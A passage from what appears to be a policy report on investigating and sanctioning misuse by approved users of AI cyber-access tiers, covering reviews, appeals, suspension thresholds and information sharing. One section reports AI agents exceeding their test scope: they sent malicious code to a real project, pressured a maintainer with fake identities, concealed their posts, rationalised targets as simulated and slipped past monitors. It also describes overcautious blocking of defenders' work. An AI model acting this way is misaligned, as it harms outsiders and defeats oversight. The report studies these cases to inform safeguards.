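### Five causes that leave the same log

The tester may be stealing payroll records. Somebody may have stolen his credentials. He may have a contract with one of the payroll company's clients and have wrongly assumed that it covered the client's suppliers. The payroll company may have hired the firm on Friday, and nobody had updated the list yet. Or he may have told the agent to test a client, and the agent moved on to the payroll company on its own.

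| Cause | Best evidence for it | What could mislead the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | No permission, the user's own device, attempts to hide the target | Honest work with late paperwork |
| Thief | An unfamiliar device, or the real owner working elsewhere at the same time | A guilty user who claims theft |
| Careless user | Valid permission for a neighbouring system, and open records of the work | A real contract used as cover |
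| Legitimate work misread | The target's owner confirms the test | A forged authorisation |
| Agent beyond its instructions | Narrow instructions, and nobody approved the extra step | A user who kept the instructions vague on purpose |

The investigator should first check whether someone stole the account, because account records can often settle this without anyone reading a prompt. If the session came from the tester's managed laptop after a phishing-resistant sign-in, theft is less likely, although malware on the laptop could still have let someone else use the account. Asking the tester is of limited help, because a guilty tester also has reason to blame a thief.

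Carelessness and malice are harder to tell apart. Careless testers usually leave the mistake visible, for example by naming the wrong system in their notes to the client, and they stop when someone points it out. Malicious testers are more likely to label the work with another client's name. Neither sign is conclusive, so a first incident with no concealment and no damage will often remain ambiguous.

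### When the agent went beyond its instructions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, handled a case of this kind in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access and, as a trusted testing partner, switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

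In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

This behaviour began on 25 July and went unnoticed until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff started reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. The agent had also edited its earlier posts to look harmless when someone challenged it in public, which is a good reason for investigators to save copies of public pages early.

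Much like an approved red team, AISI had permission for offensive work and fewer safeguards. An investigator who saw only that its account had sent malicious code to a stranger's project might well have suspected its staff. The staff's instructions to the agent are much better evidence of their intent.

In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the task so that the agent wrongly concluded that it could succeed only by going out of scope. AISI also hadn't specifically told it to avoid deceiving people. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* that AISI's rules did prohibit certain hacking methods. Both accounts could be true, but an investigator should ask for the exact instructions rather than rely on a summary.

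Two inquiries reported in October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI in a simulation. They added to Mythos 5's notes up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16 in place, the model still attacked in every sample, even though it usually said when asked separately that doing so would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. It often gave invalid reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated.

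Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. According to Deutscher, Anthropic's researchers suspect a kind of momentum, in which the model's notes and earlier actions imply that someone has already approved what it is doing.

The problem extends beyond one run and one company's models. Across 100 other simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples. The rate fell to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, but these later Claude models also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, so they may behave less well in ordinary use. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with newer releases, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret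 because the model usually stated in its reasoning that its tools' results were fabricated.

Given these findings, an agent's own explanation is weak evidence for an investigator. If the agent wrote that the payroll company was part of an exercise, that neither clears nor incriminates the tester. Asking the model afterwards whether the action was in scope doesn't help either, because Mythos 5 could answer correctly and still attack. Automated reviewers may also accept bad reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at Anthropic, because the model's reasoning would have justified its actions.

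The investigator should put the user's instructions, the agent's actions and any approvals in chronological order. If a tester named only his client's systems and was asleep when the agent went beyond them, he was at most careless about supervising it. If he read a message saying that the agent had reached a payroll company and told it to continue, he shares the blame.

A wrong description of the environment can also cause trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. An approved user who made that mistake would need help with their set-up more than punishment.

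### What an honest tester can produce quickly

An honest tester can usually send a signed authorisation within an hour or two, since it also protects them from prosecution. It should name the systems, the dates and someone who had the authority to approve the test. The tester can also name a contact at the client, whom the investigator should call on a publicly listed number, as an auditor would. If an AI agent did the work, the tester should send the instructions it was given and the record of what it did on the testing firm's machines, which the AI company may never have received.

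Other users have different evidence. An in-house team can point to the colleague who owns the system. An independent researcher can show the software maker's published rules, along with photographs or logs of a laboratory copy. A client's confidentiality clause may prevent the tester from sharing the whole contract, but a page redacted except for the target and dates is enough to start with.

In this case, the tester's authorisation might come from a furniture retailer that uses the payroll company. The investigator has to notice that the retailer can't normally give permission to attack its supplier's systems, so the test would be unauthorised even if the document, client and phone number were all genuine.

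The client might not answer the phone at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, so the company should keep the agent paused until Monday and give the tester a fair chance to respond before treating the missing confirmation as suspicious.

### When to warn the suspect

The company should normally tell the user about the flag straight away, because most flagged users are likely to be honest and can explain their work faster than anyone else. The message can give the time of the flagged activity and the general concern, and ask to see the authorisation for the work.

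The company has good reason to wait before alerting the user if they could destroy records that the company hasn't yet secured, or if a warning might lead them to publish stolen data. The police may also ask for a delay. If the company suspects that the account has been stolen, it should phone the owner on a number it already had, because the thief may be reading the owner's email.

Pausing an agent alerts its user, so the company sometimes has to choose between protecting the evidence and stopping the harm. When a real victim is at risk, it should stop the harm. To avoid losing evidence in those cases, it should preserve the records before pausing the agent, ideally within seconds and without human help.

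Secrecy needs a time limit, or an honest user could remain under suspicion for months without knowing it. Ten working days would be reasonable, and a senior person outside the investigation should approve any extension. Secrecy may need to last longer when the police have made a request.

### Who reviews the flag when the customer is the suspect

Now suppose the tester is guilty. He has a real contract with the furniture retailer and is using it as cover to steal payroll records. He also leads the firm's three-person security team, and he resigned on Friday. The result depends heavily on who reads the alert.

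The AI company's reviewer reads the flagged conversations and sees that the tester named the payroll company as the target from the start. That rules out an agent straying to this target on its own, and the sign-in records make a stolen account unlikely. The AI company can reach a sound decision on Sunday without the firm's help.

The investigation could still go wrong. If the tester is the firm's registered security contact, the reviewer may send the questions to the suspect himself. He will reply that the retailer's contract covers its suppliers, and a reviewer who has never worked on a penetration test might believe him. The reviewer also doesn't know about the resignation, which anyone in the office would know about. The reviewer may also have to read confidential details of the retailer's weaknesses to investigate one man.

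OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews ChatGPT conversations flagged for planned violence. Trained staff read the conversation in context, including the user's earlier behaviour, and then dismiss the flag, escalate it or act on a violation. If they see an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. The same process would suit access tiers, but the reviewers would need different expertise, since a threat of violence is usually easier for a layperson to recognise than an unauthorised penetration test.

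**Only the customer reviews the alert.** It goes to the firm's security queue, which the suspect runs. He marks it as authorised work for the retailer and closes it. If he reports back to the AI company at all, he says the alert was a false positive. He may also have administrator rights to delete the conversations.

With an honest reviewer, this arrangement could be the best of the three. A colleague would know about the resignation and could check the contract in minutes. Anthropic says many customers wanted their own people to do the review because those people were already trained and cleared to see sensitive material. But Help Net Security reports that eight members of a group that includes the largest US banks helped define the design. A large bank's security team mostly watches other departments, while at a testing firm the security team may be the same few people who have offensive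 access.

Even an honest manager may prefer to handle the matter quietly, as Aaron Alexis's employer did. According to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026), enterprise customers can now keep their prompts and answers on their own servers. If that applies to Mythos inside the access tiers, customers would be reviewing their own use where the safeguards are lowest.

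**The AI company sees only category and severity.** It gets a label such as "cyber, high severity" for the tester's account, while the firm gets the full alert. The suspect can no longer suppress the flag, because the company knows it exists and can insist on an answer. But the label is weak evidence against a penetration tester, so the company must either cut off a tester who may be honest or accept the firm's explanation.

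An honest tester can clear himself by sharing the content, as OpenAI allows, but a guilty one could send only harmless conversations that name the retailer. The keyed fingerprints suggested for audits would show whether he had altered those conversations. To keep him from choosing which ones to send, the company would also need to specify the sessions it wants by time and account. If he then refuses or says he has lost them, the company still can't prove misuse, but it has a fair reason not to restore his access.

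| Suspect | AI company reads the content | Customer alone reviews it | AI company sees category and severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior tester | Works if the reviewer understands testing | Works if the firm is willing to report him | Works if the firm shares the evidence |
| Head of security | Works if the company contacts somebody else | The suspect can close the alert | The suspect chooses the evidence, but the company can insist on an answer |
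| Owner of the firm | Works, with little help from inside | Fails | The company has to act on a label or find an outside reviewer |

### A second contact and an independent reviewer

An easy improvement is to have every organisation name a second contact when it applies, such as its finance director or lawyer. This person should not use the model, belong to the security team or report to anyone who does either. For each serious flag, they would automatically receive the account name, the time and the general concern, but not the user's prompts.

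In the invented case, the finance director knows that the tester has resigned, and she can ask him for the payroll company's signed permission. She can't judge whether an exploit is routine, but she doesn't need to. If he can't produce the permission by Monday afternoon, she will have learned more than the AI company could from a severity label.

She might still protect the firm, especially if reporting the tester could cost it a major contract. The monitoring system should therefore notify the AI company directly that a serious flag exists, and the company should require both contacts to confirm how the firm resolved it. The company would learn slightly more than Anthropic does under its customer-review design, but it wouldn't see any conversation text.

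An independent reviewer is more useful when the suspect controls the evidence. The AI company could hire one on the same terms as an independent auditor. Arranging this takes days, so it can't replace the pause in the first hour. It is also expensive, so the company should reserve it for serious flags where the suspect leads the security team, owns the firm or disputes the firm's account.

If the suspect owns a very small firm, the second contact may be the owner's spouse or business partner. An individual researcher has no suitable second contact. For these users, the AI company or an independent reviewer needs to be able to read the flagged content, because otherwise investigators would have only the suspect's account.

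Whatever the design, the suspect should have no part in the investigation, let alone oversee it, as Peter Williams did at Trenchant.

### Deciding and recording the reasons

The investigator should choose the cause that best fits the evidence, and say so if two remain plausible. Reviewers must be able to mark a case "unresolved", because otherwise they will have to clear or condemn users in doubtful cases. A second reviewer should check any finding of deliberate misuse before the company imposes a lasting penalty.

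The case file can be a page long. For the payroll case, it would record what raised the flag, who opened which conversations, what the tester and the second contact said, and why the investigator rejected theft, carelessness and an overreaching agent as explanations. It should also state what new evidence would change the finding, since the tester may appeal. If the work was legitimate, the file should explain why. The company can then delete the preserved conversations and keep only the short explanation, which should have its own deletion date.

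After confirming a case, the company should search for similar ones and check that the search covers the right records. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases of Claude reaching real systems during tests, and found three. It later found that this search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access, and that set contained a fourth case. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases of similar severity. Searching customers' conversations this widely would be a serious intrusion, so with approved users the company should start with account records and targets.

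### Staffing the reviews

People who have worked as penetration testers or incident responders should judge the difficult cyber cases, because they know what a normal authorisation looks like and which excuses make sense. Biologists should judge the biology flags. Generalists can do the first check of sign-ins, seat lists and registered tests, which also means fewer people read customers' conversations.

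Suppose 100 flags arrive each week. Reviewing each one for half an hour takes 50 hours, and if 20 of them also need four hours each from a specialist, that adds 80. Four people working 35 hours a week could cover this. But keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or nearly five people before holidays and illness. A small programme could instead keep a specialist on call and have software pause the most dangerous sessions until that person logs in.

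Hiring from such a small profession creates conflicts of interest. A reviewer may have worked for the flagged firm or may hope to work for its competitor. The company should ask about such ties before assigning each case, and bar reviewers from using case material in their own research or bug-bounty work. Former testers may also be too forgiving of habits they share, such as starting a test before the signed permission arrives, so it helps to pair them with an investigator who has handled fraud or account theft.

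## Narrowing, suspending and revoking access

The company has to decide how much access to take away after an investigation, or during one if harm may be under way. Its options range from a warning, which barely affects an honest user, to a ban, which could put a small firm out of business.

| Response | What the user loses | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing yet | A careless first step outside the approved scope, with no damage |
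| Narrowing | Some of the lowered safeguards | Repeated drift, or a case the investigator can't resolve |
| Suspending one user | That person's access to the tier, for a time | Stolen credentials, or one employee under suspicion |
| Suspending the organisation | Everyone's access to the tier, for a time | The suspect runs the account, or the customer refuses an audit |
| Revocation | The tier, with no date for getting it back | Lies on the application, or deliberate misuse that the organisation joined in or hid |
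| Ban on related accounts | Everything the company sells, including through new accounts and firms | Confirmed serious misuse by someone likely to come back |

Narrowing access suits doubtful cases because most honest work can continue. If Anthropic moved a red team down to Defense Access, the team could still analyse malware and confirm vulnerabilities while it looked for a missing authorisation. Anthropic already lets some applicants use a lower tier while it reviews their application for a higher one, so moving a customer down should be practical. A company could also narrow access by target, letting a testing firm develop exploits only for tests it has registered.

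According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page for Daybreak, users who lose trusted access keep their ordinary ChatGPT account and old chats. A ban takes those away too. Before banning a related account, the company should have good evidence that the same person controls it, such as a shared device and payment card rather than just a shared university network.

### What the contracts allow

Both companies can use any of these responses almost at will. OpenAI's participant terms let it take any action it considers necessary "in its sole discretion", including suspending or ending access without a refund. It can also let a customer continue on new conditions. Anthropic can likewise narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion after policy violations. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email that a customer published, gives the slightly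 different grounds of activity outside the approved use cases. According to ConductAtlas' *Service Termination and Suspension Rights*, a summary of Anthropic's API terms, Anthropic can also close an account for any reason with 30 days' notice.

Terms that let an AI company restrict access at its "sole discretion" are useful during an attack, when there is no time to argue about the contract. But a testing firm that has promised a client a report in ten days can't tell from those terms whether a disputed flag will interrupt its access for an hour or a month. The AI company could keep its legal freedom and still publish the responses it normally uses, how long they last and who approves them.

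According to OpenAI's technical guide to its cyber models, the company may temporarily revoke an organisation's access if its traffic crosses certain thresholds, and the organisation's requests then return an error. OpenAI may also block individual requests from customers with zero data retention, sometimes halfway through an answer. The guide tells customers to contact support if they need access restored "before the 7-day period ends", which implies that a temporary revocation normally lasts a week.

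If a customer has supplied identifiers for its individual users, OpenAI warns a user and has a human review the case before cutting off that user's access. In its guide, OpenAI doesn't promise either step before cutting off a whole organisation, although doing so harms many more honest people.

Users can also lose access without any suspicion of misuse. OpenAI may remove an individual's Daybreak approval if they switch off a required security setting or no longer have a qualifying hardware key. Correcting the problem doesn't automatically restore access, and the user has to verify their identity again. A company should record these removals separately from removals for misuse, because someone who later reads "revoked" in a file could easily assume the user was accused of misuse.

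### How much evidence each response needs

The test for pausing an agent works for every response: the company should act when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Here *p* is the probability of misuse, *H* the harm that the response would avert, and *C* its cost to an honest user. Rearranging gives the threshold for *p*:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If misuse would do $5 million of harm, a suspension that costs an honest customer $50,000 is justified when the probability of misuse is above 1%. The threshold is 0.1% for narrowing access if that costs the customer $5,000, and 29% for a permanent ban that costs $2 million.

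These amounts are invented, but the suspension cost is plausible. If the 24 testers at the firm described earlier each lost $400 of work a day, suspending all of them for five working days would cost $48,000. Suspending one tester would cost $2,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.04%. Identifiers for each user therefore let the company act much sooner, without suspending the other 23 testers.

The rule is much too harsh if applied naively. In the earlier example, about 8% of first flags were correct, and 59% of the flags that survived a second review were correct. Under these thresholds, the company could suspend every user on a first flag and permanently ban every user whose flag survived the second review, even though 41% of the banned users would be honest.

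Each response should be compared with the next milder one, not only with doing nothing. Suppose that narrowing access averts 60% of the $5 million in harm, suspension 95% and a ban all of it. A ban is then justified over a suspension only if its extra cost is less than the additional $250,000 of harm it averts.

| Response | Cost to an honest customer | Threshold if each response averts $5 million | Harm averted under the new assumption | Threshold compared with the next milder response |
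|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | $5,000 | 0.1% | $3 million | 0.2% |
| Suspension | $50,000 | 1% | $4.75 million | 2.5% |
| Permanent ban | $2 million | 29% | $5 million | 89% |

Banning an innocent user costs $1.95 million more than suspending them, and banning a guilty one averts only $250,000 more harm, so the company should be about 89% sure of guilt before it imposes a ban. This fits the common intuition that suspicion can justify a temporary suspension but a permanent ban needs near proof.

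A suspension that costs an honest firm $50,000 a week would cost it as much as a ban after 40 weeks. A company that suspends people on weak evidence therefore has to investigate quickly.

### What the rule leaves out

The harm from misuse varies widely between tiers. If a biology user could do $5 billion of harm, the first formula would justify a permanent ban at a 0.04% probability of misuse. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 approved users were misusing their access, a base rate of 0.1%, so every user would be above the threshold before doing anything suspicious. That may be a reason not to offer the tier, but it isn't evidence against any particular user. The company should require evidence specific to the person before imposing a lasting penalty, however large *H* is.

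The rule also adds up losses that fall on different people. Strangers suffer most of the harm from misuse, the honest user suffers from a wrongful suspension, and the AI company may lose little either way. A $50,000 loss that is trivial for a bank could ruin a five-person firm. The company's interests may also distort its decisions, since it loses far more revenue by removing a large customer than by removing an independent researcher.

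Errors also tend to affect the same people repeatedly. If a researcher's specialised work leads the company to wrongly narrow their access every month, the twelve narrowings cost the researcher $60,000 in a year, more than a single suspension would. The company should count its earlier mistakes about a user in *C*, and adjust the detector after clearing that user.

Some users will leave instead. Matt Brown, a penetration tester, is buying hardware to run AI models himself because he finds the big companies' rules unpredictable, according to VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026). Dishonest users can also move to downloadable models, so *H* should include only the harm that the response would prevent.

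Losing access during an attack can seriously harm defenders. *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), says an internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with Claude Opus and Fable, but the safeguards treated the exploits and logs as an attack and blocked many requests. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on their own machines and used it to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,000 actions.

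Hugging Face ran into refusals from ordinary safeguards, but a suspended security team would face the same refusals. If a suspension in the middle of an attack would cost an honest hospital $5 million, the probability of misuse needed to justify it rises from 1% to 50%. The company should ask whether a customer is responding to an incident before it cuts off the whole team.

### The television ban and other complaints

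On 23 October 2026 OpenAI banned a security researcher who uses the name log4j on X, two days after he published his work on reverse-engineering the software of his own Samsung television. OpenAI cited "cyber abuse" in its notice. He said that he lost about $500 in credit and that he had never used OpenAI's models to find or exploit vulnerabilities.

Three days later, OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni responded publicly to complaints about such bans. *Reverse Engineer Anything* (Koebler, 2026) reports that he wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that OpenAI doesn't prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, its coding agent. The researcher got his account back on 3 November, after 11 days. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI apologised by email for having "incorrectly deactivated" it.

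The only public copy of the email is the researcher's screenshot, and it doesn't mention reverse engineering or any change in policy. His account is also the only evidence of what he did with the model. But Gogineni's statement is independent evidence that OpenAI was making this kind of mistake, and the apology, if genuine, establishes that this ban was one.

If his account is accurate, the ban was also wrong under OpenAI's own abuse policy, because the owner of a television can normally give himself permission to study it. The terms for approved customers also expressly allow "privacy-protective" work and vulnerability analysis that doesn't enable harm or target live systems without authorisation. Grimmelmann (2026) writes in *Cheap AI-Assisted Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* that existing law generally allows reverse engineering too, but has relied on the difficulty of the work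 to separate permissible study from copying and theft. AI reduces that difficulty, so OpenAI did have a real problem to solve.

Several other people have complained, with much less evidence. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer says he received a cyber abuse warning about a day after using Codex to build a tool for exporting account records from his own company's software. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter says OpenAI banned him after he pasted in the CVs of candidates for offensive security jobs. VPNLab reports two more cases from users' own posts. One user says OpenAI banned their four-year-old account after they tried a reverse-engineering tool with Codex, and a developer says he received a warning after a security review of his own code.

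| Complaint | Evidence beyond the user's word | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Television researcher | An OpenAI engineer's public statement about such blocks, and a screenshot of the apology | Account restored after 11 days |
| Developer with the export tool | OpenAI replied to his suggestions but didn't confirm his account of the case | Warning upheld |
| Recruiter | None | Appeal refused |
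| User of a four-year-old account | The engineer's general statement | Not reported |
| Developer reviewing his own code | The engineer's general statement | Not reported |

People who have done something wrong also post complaints, so cases with little or no outside evidence shouldn't count for much individually. None of the complainants is known to have held an access tier. A reviewer would have seen in an approved user's file why the person was working on exploits or firmware, which should prevent some of these mistakes.

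The best-documented error affecting approved users was at OpenAI, which says it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts affected. It called this "our error" and apologised, but the users had to reapply under current requirements with no guarantee of approval. It isn't clear whether the error had let in people who should have failed the checks. If it had, a new check was reasonable, but OpenAI could have given people a few weeks to complete it before cutting them off.

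### How the appeals process performs

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says that OpenAI considers the severity of a violation and any earlier violations, and that users can appeal by email or through support. OpenAI "may" notify the user of its reasons and "may" reassess the decision in light of new information.

The developer with the export tool says he explained his project in his appeal. OpenAI upheld the warning without telling him which request had triggered it, which rule it broke or what to avoid in future. The recruiter says he received a template reply that closed his case to further appeals. Another forum thread, *Account Deactivated*, includes what appears to be a reply from OpenAI's support staff confirming that a review upheld a ban and declining to give more information. That ban may have had nothing to do with security work, but the reply suggests that refusing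 to give reasons is OpenAI's practice and not just a claim by disappointed users.

In a different thread, also titled *Account Deactivated*, a user says OpenAI told him that his ban was a mistake and that it would restore his account. According to him, OpenAI didn't restore it, and wrote in July 2026 that it was upholding its decision to issue a warning. If he is quoting these messages accurately, OpenAI contradicted itself and described a ban as a warning.

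The television researcher did get his account back, but prominent programmers had taken up the issue and an OpenAI engineer had answered them in public. Even then, it took OpenAI another eight days. It's impossible to tell whether an unknown user with the same case would have succeeded.

Anthropic publishes figures on appeals, but those below cover all kinds of accounts and predate its current access tiers. From January to June 2025, Anthropic banned about 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and overturned 1,000 bans, or about 3% of those appealed. In the previous six months, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security*, it banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, or about 4% of those appealed.

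If few appeals succeed, nearly all the bans may have been right, or reviewers may have mostly repeated the original judgment. Appeals also aren't a representative sample of bans, since many honest users don't appeal and many guilty ones do. To find out how often its decisions are wrong, a company would need new reviewers to re-examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

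Anthropic has two sensible arrangements. Banned users of its consumer plans can still log in to export their data, according to its appeals page. Approved cyber users can send a blocked request to a team that reviews the specific block, according to the approval email, so they can correct a small error before it becomes a suspension.

### Reasons, deadlines and a second reviewer

An honest user who doesn't know what triggered a penalty can't send the right evidence or avoid the problem next time. The developer with the export tool asked OpenAI for the conversation that caused the warning, the section of the policy it broke, and a brief explanation. OpenAI replied that the request was useful feedback and that it had no timeline to share.

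The main objection to giving detailed reasons is that they help users evade detection. An attacker who learns that one request triggered a ban can rephrase it and try again, and someone with hundreds of accounts could repeat this to work out what the classifier flags. This is a strong argument for giving little detail to anonymous users. It is weaker in an access tier, where each new account requires another identity check, but a dishonest professional could still use a precise explanation to avoid detection.

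The company can reduce this risk by describing what the user did without saying how it found out. In the payroll case from earlier, it could name the payroll company and write that an agent on the tester's account tried to break into it at 2:40 on Sunday morning, that the target wasn't on the firm's list of registered tests, and that the approval covers only registered targets. An honest tester would then know what to send in reply, while a guilty one would learn very little because he already knew what he had attacked. The notice should omit detection thresholds, links to other accounts and the names of people who gave tips.

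Appeal deadlines have to match the penalty, because an appeal that takes eleven days can't shorten a seven-day suspension. A reasonable target would be for a person to reply within one working day and decide within three whether to lift the suspension. A final decision on revocation could take 20 working days. If the company needs longer, a senior person outside the case should approve the extension, and the company should restore access by default, with some safeguards back in place, unless there is a specific danger.

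The person who decides an appeal shouldn't be the one who imposed the penalty, or report to them. The reviewer should see the user's evidence as well as the original flag, and be able to choose a milder response. A reviewer who can only uphold or cancel a ban may uphold it when the right response was to narrow the user's access for two weeks. Specialists who can do second reviews are scarce, so the company could guarantee a review for every suspension and revocation, and offer one for warnings only when they count towards a later penalty.

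If a user's appeal succeeds, the company should restore their access tier without requiring a new application, return any lost credit, and correct the record with everyone who received it.

### How clearance holders contest a revocation

People who lose a US security clearance have stronger procedural rights. A 1995 executive order entitles them to a written explanation as detailed as national security permits, and to the documents behind the decision if they ask and the law allows it. They can hire a lawyer at their own expense, reply in writing and appear in person before someone other than the investigators. They can then appeal to a panel of at least three people, normally including two from outside the security field. Defence contractors' employees can question witnesses at a hearing before an administrative judge.

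The system still favours the government. Officials resolve doubts in favour of national security, and an agency head can withhold parts of the procedure that would expose secrets. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) leaves courts very little room to review the merits of a decision. The order's protections cover denials and revocations but not suspensions, so a person can lose access for months before getting a chance to contest the reasons.

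An AI company should give users a written explanation, because the government provides one even when the underlying facts are secret. Full hearings would be too slow and expensive for most disputes over an access tier. A three-person panel with a majority from outside the safety team would be worthwhile before revoking a whole organisation's access, since dozens of people may depend on that access.

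The suspension gap matters for AI companies because they will probably suspend users far more often than they revoke access. If users can appeal only after a final decision, a company can avoid appeals by never making one.

### Who should hear about a revocation

Revoking access doesn't take back what the user has already made or stolen. Working exploits, malware and stolen records stay on the user's machine, and the user may already have sold them.

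If an exploit for an unpatched flaw may be in the wrong hands, the AI company should tell the software's maker the same day and include enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The warning doesn't need to name the user, so the company can send it before deciding whether the user is guilty. If only the customer holds the conversation text, the company may have no details to pass on, so the contract should require customers to help with such warnings even after they lose access.

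The targets of an attack need to hear about it just as quickly. Under the GDPR, a payroll company that has lost personal data may have only 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify a regulator, and it can't warn its customers until it knows.

Cloud providers also have to know when a customer's access is revoked, because the customer may reach the same model through several of them. Anthropic lets approved customers link up to ten Amazon or Google cloud accounts to its verification portal. Revoking only the customer's direct account with Anthropic could leave the others working. The company should switch off access for every linked account at once and then test that requests from each one fail.

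Companies usually have no general legal duty to report a customer's crime to the police, but they should report it when they have good evidence of serious harm or someone is in danger. OpenAI said it had shared information with the relevant authorities after banning two covert influence operations in October 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). Privacy law limits how much conversation text a company may share voluntarily, so the company should preserve the text and let the police obtain a legal order for what it can't share voluntarily.

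California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. One of the main categories of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in one incident. Most misuse by an approved user would fall far short of that threshold.

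The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must report serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths, serious damage to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The act's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. If an approved tester knocked out part of a power grid, the first report would probably be due before investigators knew whether it was deliberate. The company should send what it knows and label the cause as undetermined.

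Theft of payroll records might not trigger either law's reporting duty. A company that reports only when the law requires it would therefore not disclose most of the cases other organisations could learn from.

### Sharing information between AI companies

After one company removes a user, that user can apply to another the next day with the same genuine certificates. The second company's checks would confirm that the user is a real professional at a real firm, so only the first company could warn it about them.

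AI companies already share some information. After removing Russian-speaking malware developers, OpenAI gave technical traces of their activity to industry partners. In another case, it shared an attacker's malicious code with the security community. Several leading AI companies also agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Such sharing does little harm to honest people as long as it covers only malware samples, attack methods and the addresses of servers that attackers control.

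Sharing names is much riskier, especially if other companies automatically refuse everyone on the list. Suppose three companies each have a 1% chance of wrongly removing a given honest tester in a year. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three remove the tester is one in a million. If each company automatically copies the others' removals, the chance rises to about 3%, because one mistake by any of them is enough. In practice, the chance without a list would be higher than one in a million, because the same unusual work may look suspicious to all three. But the list would still make it much more likely that a single error shuts someone out of the whole industry.

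Each error also does more harm. A tester removed by one company can keep working with another company's model, but if every company refuses them, they may have to leave the profession or use a downloadable model that nobody monitors.

Cifas, a database of fraud cases shared by British banks and other businesses, is a workable compromise. Members are supposed to add someone only if they have evidence strong enough to take to the police, and other members should investigate for themselves before refusing that person. Entries expire, usually within six years, and people can ask to see and challenge them. Wrong entries still cause hardship, partly because a busy bank may find it easier to refuse a customer than to investigate.

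AI companies could adopt similar rules. A company would share a user's name only after confirming deliberate misuse and giving the user a chance to appeal. The entry would include a short description of the conduct and expire after perhaps three years. Companies receiving it would treat it as a reason to check their own records and ask questions. The user would get a copy unless the police had asked for secrecy. If the first company reversed its decision, it would have to send a correction within a day, and the others would have to reconsider anything they had done because of the entry.

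These rules would delay warnings about someone who is dangerous now. In an emergency, the company could immediately share technical traces and, where the law allows, the person's name, in an entry marked as unconfirmed that expires after ten working days. Lawyers should review any such scheme before it starts, because the GDPR restricts records of suspected crimes and competition law may apply when rivals agree not to serve the same people. An agreement to exchange evidence, with each company making its own decision, would be easier to defend than a shared blacklist.

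## Testing whether the system catches misuse

A company that confirms no misuse among its approved users in a year may have no offenders, or it may have ten and have missed them all. With a 10% chance of catching each offender, independently of the others, it would miss all ten about 35% of the time (0.9^10). With a 90% chance, it would almost never miss all ten. A count of zero is therefore reassuring only if the company has other evidence that its detection is good.

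On Anthropic's contractor platforms, a count of flags would have been useless for measuring misuse while logging was switched off. The later search of the transcripts was better evidence, but it also had a gap. The Next Web reports that 378 of the transcripts the search marked as high risk came from deliberate safety testing, and that staff read only 30 of those. Anthropic admits in a footnote that an attacker could probably have been hired as a red-teamer by one of its vendors, and that person's transcripts would have been among the 378. If 35 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in 20.

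An access tier has the same weakness, because reviewers expect a red team's work to look harmful.

### Staged tests

The most direct way to measure detection is to stage misuse. Authorised staff use an approved account for something outside its scope, and the company records whether the system flags it, how long that takes and what the reviewer decides.

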